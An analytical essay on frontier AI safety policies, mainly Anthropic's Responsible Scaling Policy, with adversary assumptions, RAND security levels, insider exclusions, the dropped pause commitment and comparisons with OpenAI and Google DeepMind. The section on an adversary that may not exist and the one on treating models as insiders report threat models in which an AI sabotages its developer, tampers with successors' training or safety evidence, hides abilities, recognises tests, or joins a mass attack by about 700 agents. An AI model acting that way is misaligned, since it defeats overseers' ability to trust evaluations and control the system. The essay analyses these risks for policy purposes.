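| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Users backed by top-tier states, malicious insiders and the AI itself | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming | Security at roughly SL4; controls on every employee; strong evidence that the AI is safe |

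The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

For known weapons, Anthropic considers an attacker who might have an undergraduate science degree and work alone or in a small group. It expects its protections against such attackers to meet its own recommendation, but doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

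Anthropic has little firm evidence about what such a person could do with its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's post about an earlier rewrite of the policy, explains that Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. Longer studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic has therefore applied the protections without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold, which is a cautious choice against this attacker.

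For new weapons, Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. There may be only hundreds of such specialists. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is clearest at this threshold. The attacker now has a large budget and trained staff, and Anthropic recommends that the industry respond with security at roughly SL4, the RAND level for defending against standard operations by leading states. But Anthropic's own plan sets the same minimum strength of protection as its plan for known weapons, though it covers more kinds of request. Anthropic predicts that it will meet its industry recommendations for known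 weapons and for sabotage by AI, but it doesn't predict that here.

### An adversary that may not exist

A model that an AI company relies on heavily could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. While this risk is merely plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer can argue that the risk is low mainly by pointing to the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic wants developers to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

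Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, without the company knowing, is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

The argument therefore depends more on the adversary not existing than on Anthropic's ability to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might hide more ability or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Any of these would weaken the evidence that the adversary doesn't exist, and Anthropic would then have to rely on its ability to stop the adversary, which it is less sure of.

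### When states become the adversary

Anthropic assumes the strongest human attackers only once AI can do AI research, because faster research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. It recommends that developers then make a strong case that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including a user backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The case should also cover malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

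The recommended security is still roughly SL4. But a state might well make stealing the weights of an AI that automates AI research a top priority, and SL5 is the level RAND sets for defending against top-priority operations. The attacker named in the recommendation could therefore run a stronger operation than the recommended security is meant to stop.

Anthropic would also exclude some capable actors from the adversaries it plans for. Members of a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This exclusion is based on an agreement rather than on what the actors are able to do, so it is only as reliable as the means of detecting violations.

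In its own plan for this threshold, Anthropic promises projects rather than a level of security. They include "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of keeping out the best-resourced attackers, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has finished another project, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to match or exceed the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic compared it with their attacks on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

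Anthropic hopes that paying bounty hunters to attack its classifiers will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. If the classifiers withstand the bounty hunters, that is good evidence that they would withstand similar attackers. But a state could have a large team work on breaking them for years, and it wouldn't report what it found.

### Has AI research reached the threshold?

When a company starts planning for state adversaries depends on how it defines the threshold. Anthropic's threshold is met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress is twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speedup must also be plausibly due to automation, with further acceleration likely.

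Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, a year brings two normal years of progress, so the gain is $9 \times 9 = 81$ times. The July 2026 revision also clarified that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI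 research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, Anthropic treated the threshold as met in its revised filing of 10 November.

If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company took nearly four months to say so, and a thief could have copied the weights at any time in between. Protection against states therefore has to be ready before anyone is sure that a model needs it, as Anthropic arranged for known weapons. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

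An early version of Anthropic's policy included a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a threshold. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because it didn't think anyone could predict the right buffer with confidence. That is a fair objection to the specific figure, but a company needs a margin more, even a rough one, when it can't predict how much warning it will get.

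Outsiders can't check much of the evidence about the threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, the public has to trust METR's reading of the data.

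### Leaving out skilled insiders

Anthropic has changed the adversaries in its policy several times since the first version in September 2023. One of the clearest changes came on 14 May 2025, with version 2.2. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections the same month.

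Anthropic justified the limit separately for each danger that ASL-3 security was meant to address. For biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It judged that employees added little to this risk because relatively few of them might be able to steal the weights. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as an AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

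The second reason is stronger than the first. Better security for the weights does little to reduce the risk from an AI already working inside the company. But for biological weapons, a single thief who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone access to a copy without safeguards.

Even a small number of employees can pose a substantial combined risk. If 100 people could steal the weights, and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 9.5%. With ten such people, it would be about 1%. Anthropic's explanation includes no such estimate, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the actual risk.

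Because of the exclusion, ASL-3 security also covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders, even though the numbers match. Anthropic at least stated the exclusion openly, so anyone relying on ASL-3 can see that it does not cover a skilled, dishonest employee. The 2026 policy includes malicious insiders again at the threshold for automated research, where it recommends restricting even the most privileged staff.

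### Giving up the promise to stop

Under the first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this commitment as part of a system that required specific safeguards at each level. The higher levels were largely undefined. Anthropic hoped that by the time its models reached them, governments would see the danger and help with protections that no single company could provide.

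Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated the company's plans from its recommendations and dropped the unilateral commitment at the higher levels. Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests hadn't shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some protections might also be impossible for one company acting alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

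RAND's judgement supports the change less than it first appears to, because Anthropic's most demanding recommendation is now roughly SL4, and RAND didn't say that SL4 was impossible. A company could still argue that SL4 is too expensive or too slow to build, but it would need separate evidence for that.

The argument from competition is better. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. An attack tree shows why this matters for theft. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a state would have to spend $50 million to steal the first company's model but $5 million to steal the second's. If the first company improves its security enough to raise the cost of theft to $100 million, the state can still steal the second company's model for $5 million. The extra security helps only if the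 second company improves too, or if the first company's model is better.

Anthropic kept a commitment for that last case. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either case applies. The policy requires no delay in the situation between these two cases that many people worry about most, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

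If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies continuing partly because others would create much of the risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of what it has done to warn the public. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Disclosing the gap between Anthropic's protections and its recommendations does not close that gap, but it may put pressure on governments and rivals.

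Critics object that a company can now continue even if it cannot give assurance about the risk. Nathan Calvin lists this among the Anthropic decisions that he thinks conflict with the company's stated mission, along with large computing deals and heavy spending on faster AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed decisions that required the company to give something up. They include strict biology filters, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

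Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but weaker evidence of what it will do when much more money is at stake. Commitments made in advance are meant to cover that situation.

Holden Karnofsky defended the new version in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, which points out that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. This is true, but it supports the critics as much as the company, because if Anthropic could drop the old promise when keeping it became difficult, outsiders should give limited weight to the new ones too.

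### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first. Their 2025 versions set somewhat different limits.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant background) meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It hadn't yet worked out adequate safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

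This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped the following year. OpenAI's version also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework describes attackers mostly by what a model would add to their abilities. It lists security practices for High models but doesn't tie them to one of RAND's grades, so an outsider can't easily tell which thieves the practices are meant to stop.

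Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends about SL2 for a model that gives people with low to medium resources serious help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security does much less good if other companies don't have it.

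A crime syndicate could plausibly steal a model protected only at SL2. Choosing SL2 makes sense if the people who would misuse the model can't steal it or buy a stolen copy. But a more capable thief could publish the weights, which is also the weakness in Anthropic's reasoning about insiders.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both set the limit for full automation of research at roughly security level 4 (SL4) on RAND's scale. Their agreement isn't strong evidence that SL4 is enough, because both rely on the same scale and the experts behind it disagreed most about state attackers. These comparisons also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

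### Treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan had already compared a model to an untrusted employee, and Anthropic's plan to search its development records covers human and AI insiders together.

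A developer can limit a model's permissions without deciding whether the model is hostile, just as banks limit what a single employee can transfer without accusing anyone of theft.

But controls designed for employees rely on facts about people that may not hold for AI. An employee can lose a salary or go to prison, works at human speed and usually has trouble recruiting hundreds of colleagues. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined an attack within days. A company that compares its models to insiders should therefore test its permissions against large groups of models working quickly. It should also time how long an authorised person takes to stop them all, because the ability to stop them offers little protection if they can do serious damage first.

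### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. The company had already transferred dozens of employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

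The number of fixes is hard to interpret as evidence of what an attacker could do. It shows that Anthropic's systems had many flaws and that the company can find and remove many of them, but not how many remain or whether a state could use them. An outside team that tried to steal a dummy set of weights from the new clusters would give better evidence.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the delay has a median effect of only two to three days on when dangerous AI arrives, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and didn't stop its research.

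Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the short delay to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

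If the adversary is a thief, a delay should be judged by how much it shortens the time that a model's weights exist without adequate security, even if it postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days. Suppose a company needs 30 weeks to build security that would stop most standard operations by a state, and its next model will be ready in 20. The weights will then exist for ten weeks without that security. Delaying the model by six weeks reduces this to four. These invented figures assume that the security work stays on schedule, so the transfer of staff matters at least as much as the new date.

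*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The newsletter accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by stating which grade of attacker the new clusters should withstand and letting its embedded evaluators report whether the clusters meet that standard.

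People who agree that AI development should slow down can still disagree about how far to go, because they weigh two adversaries differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.
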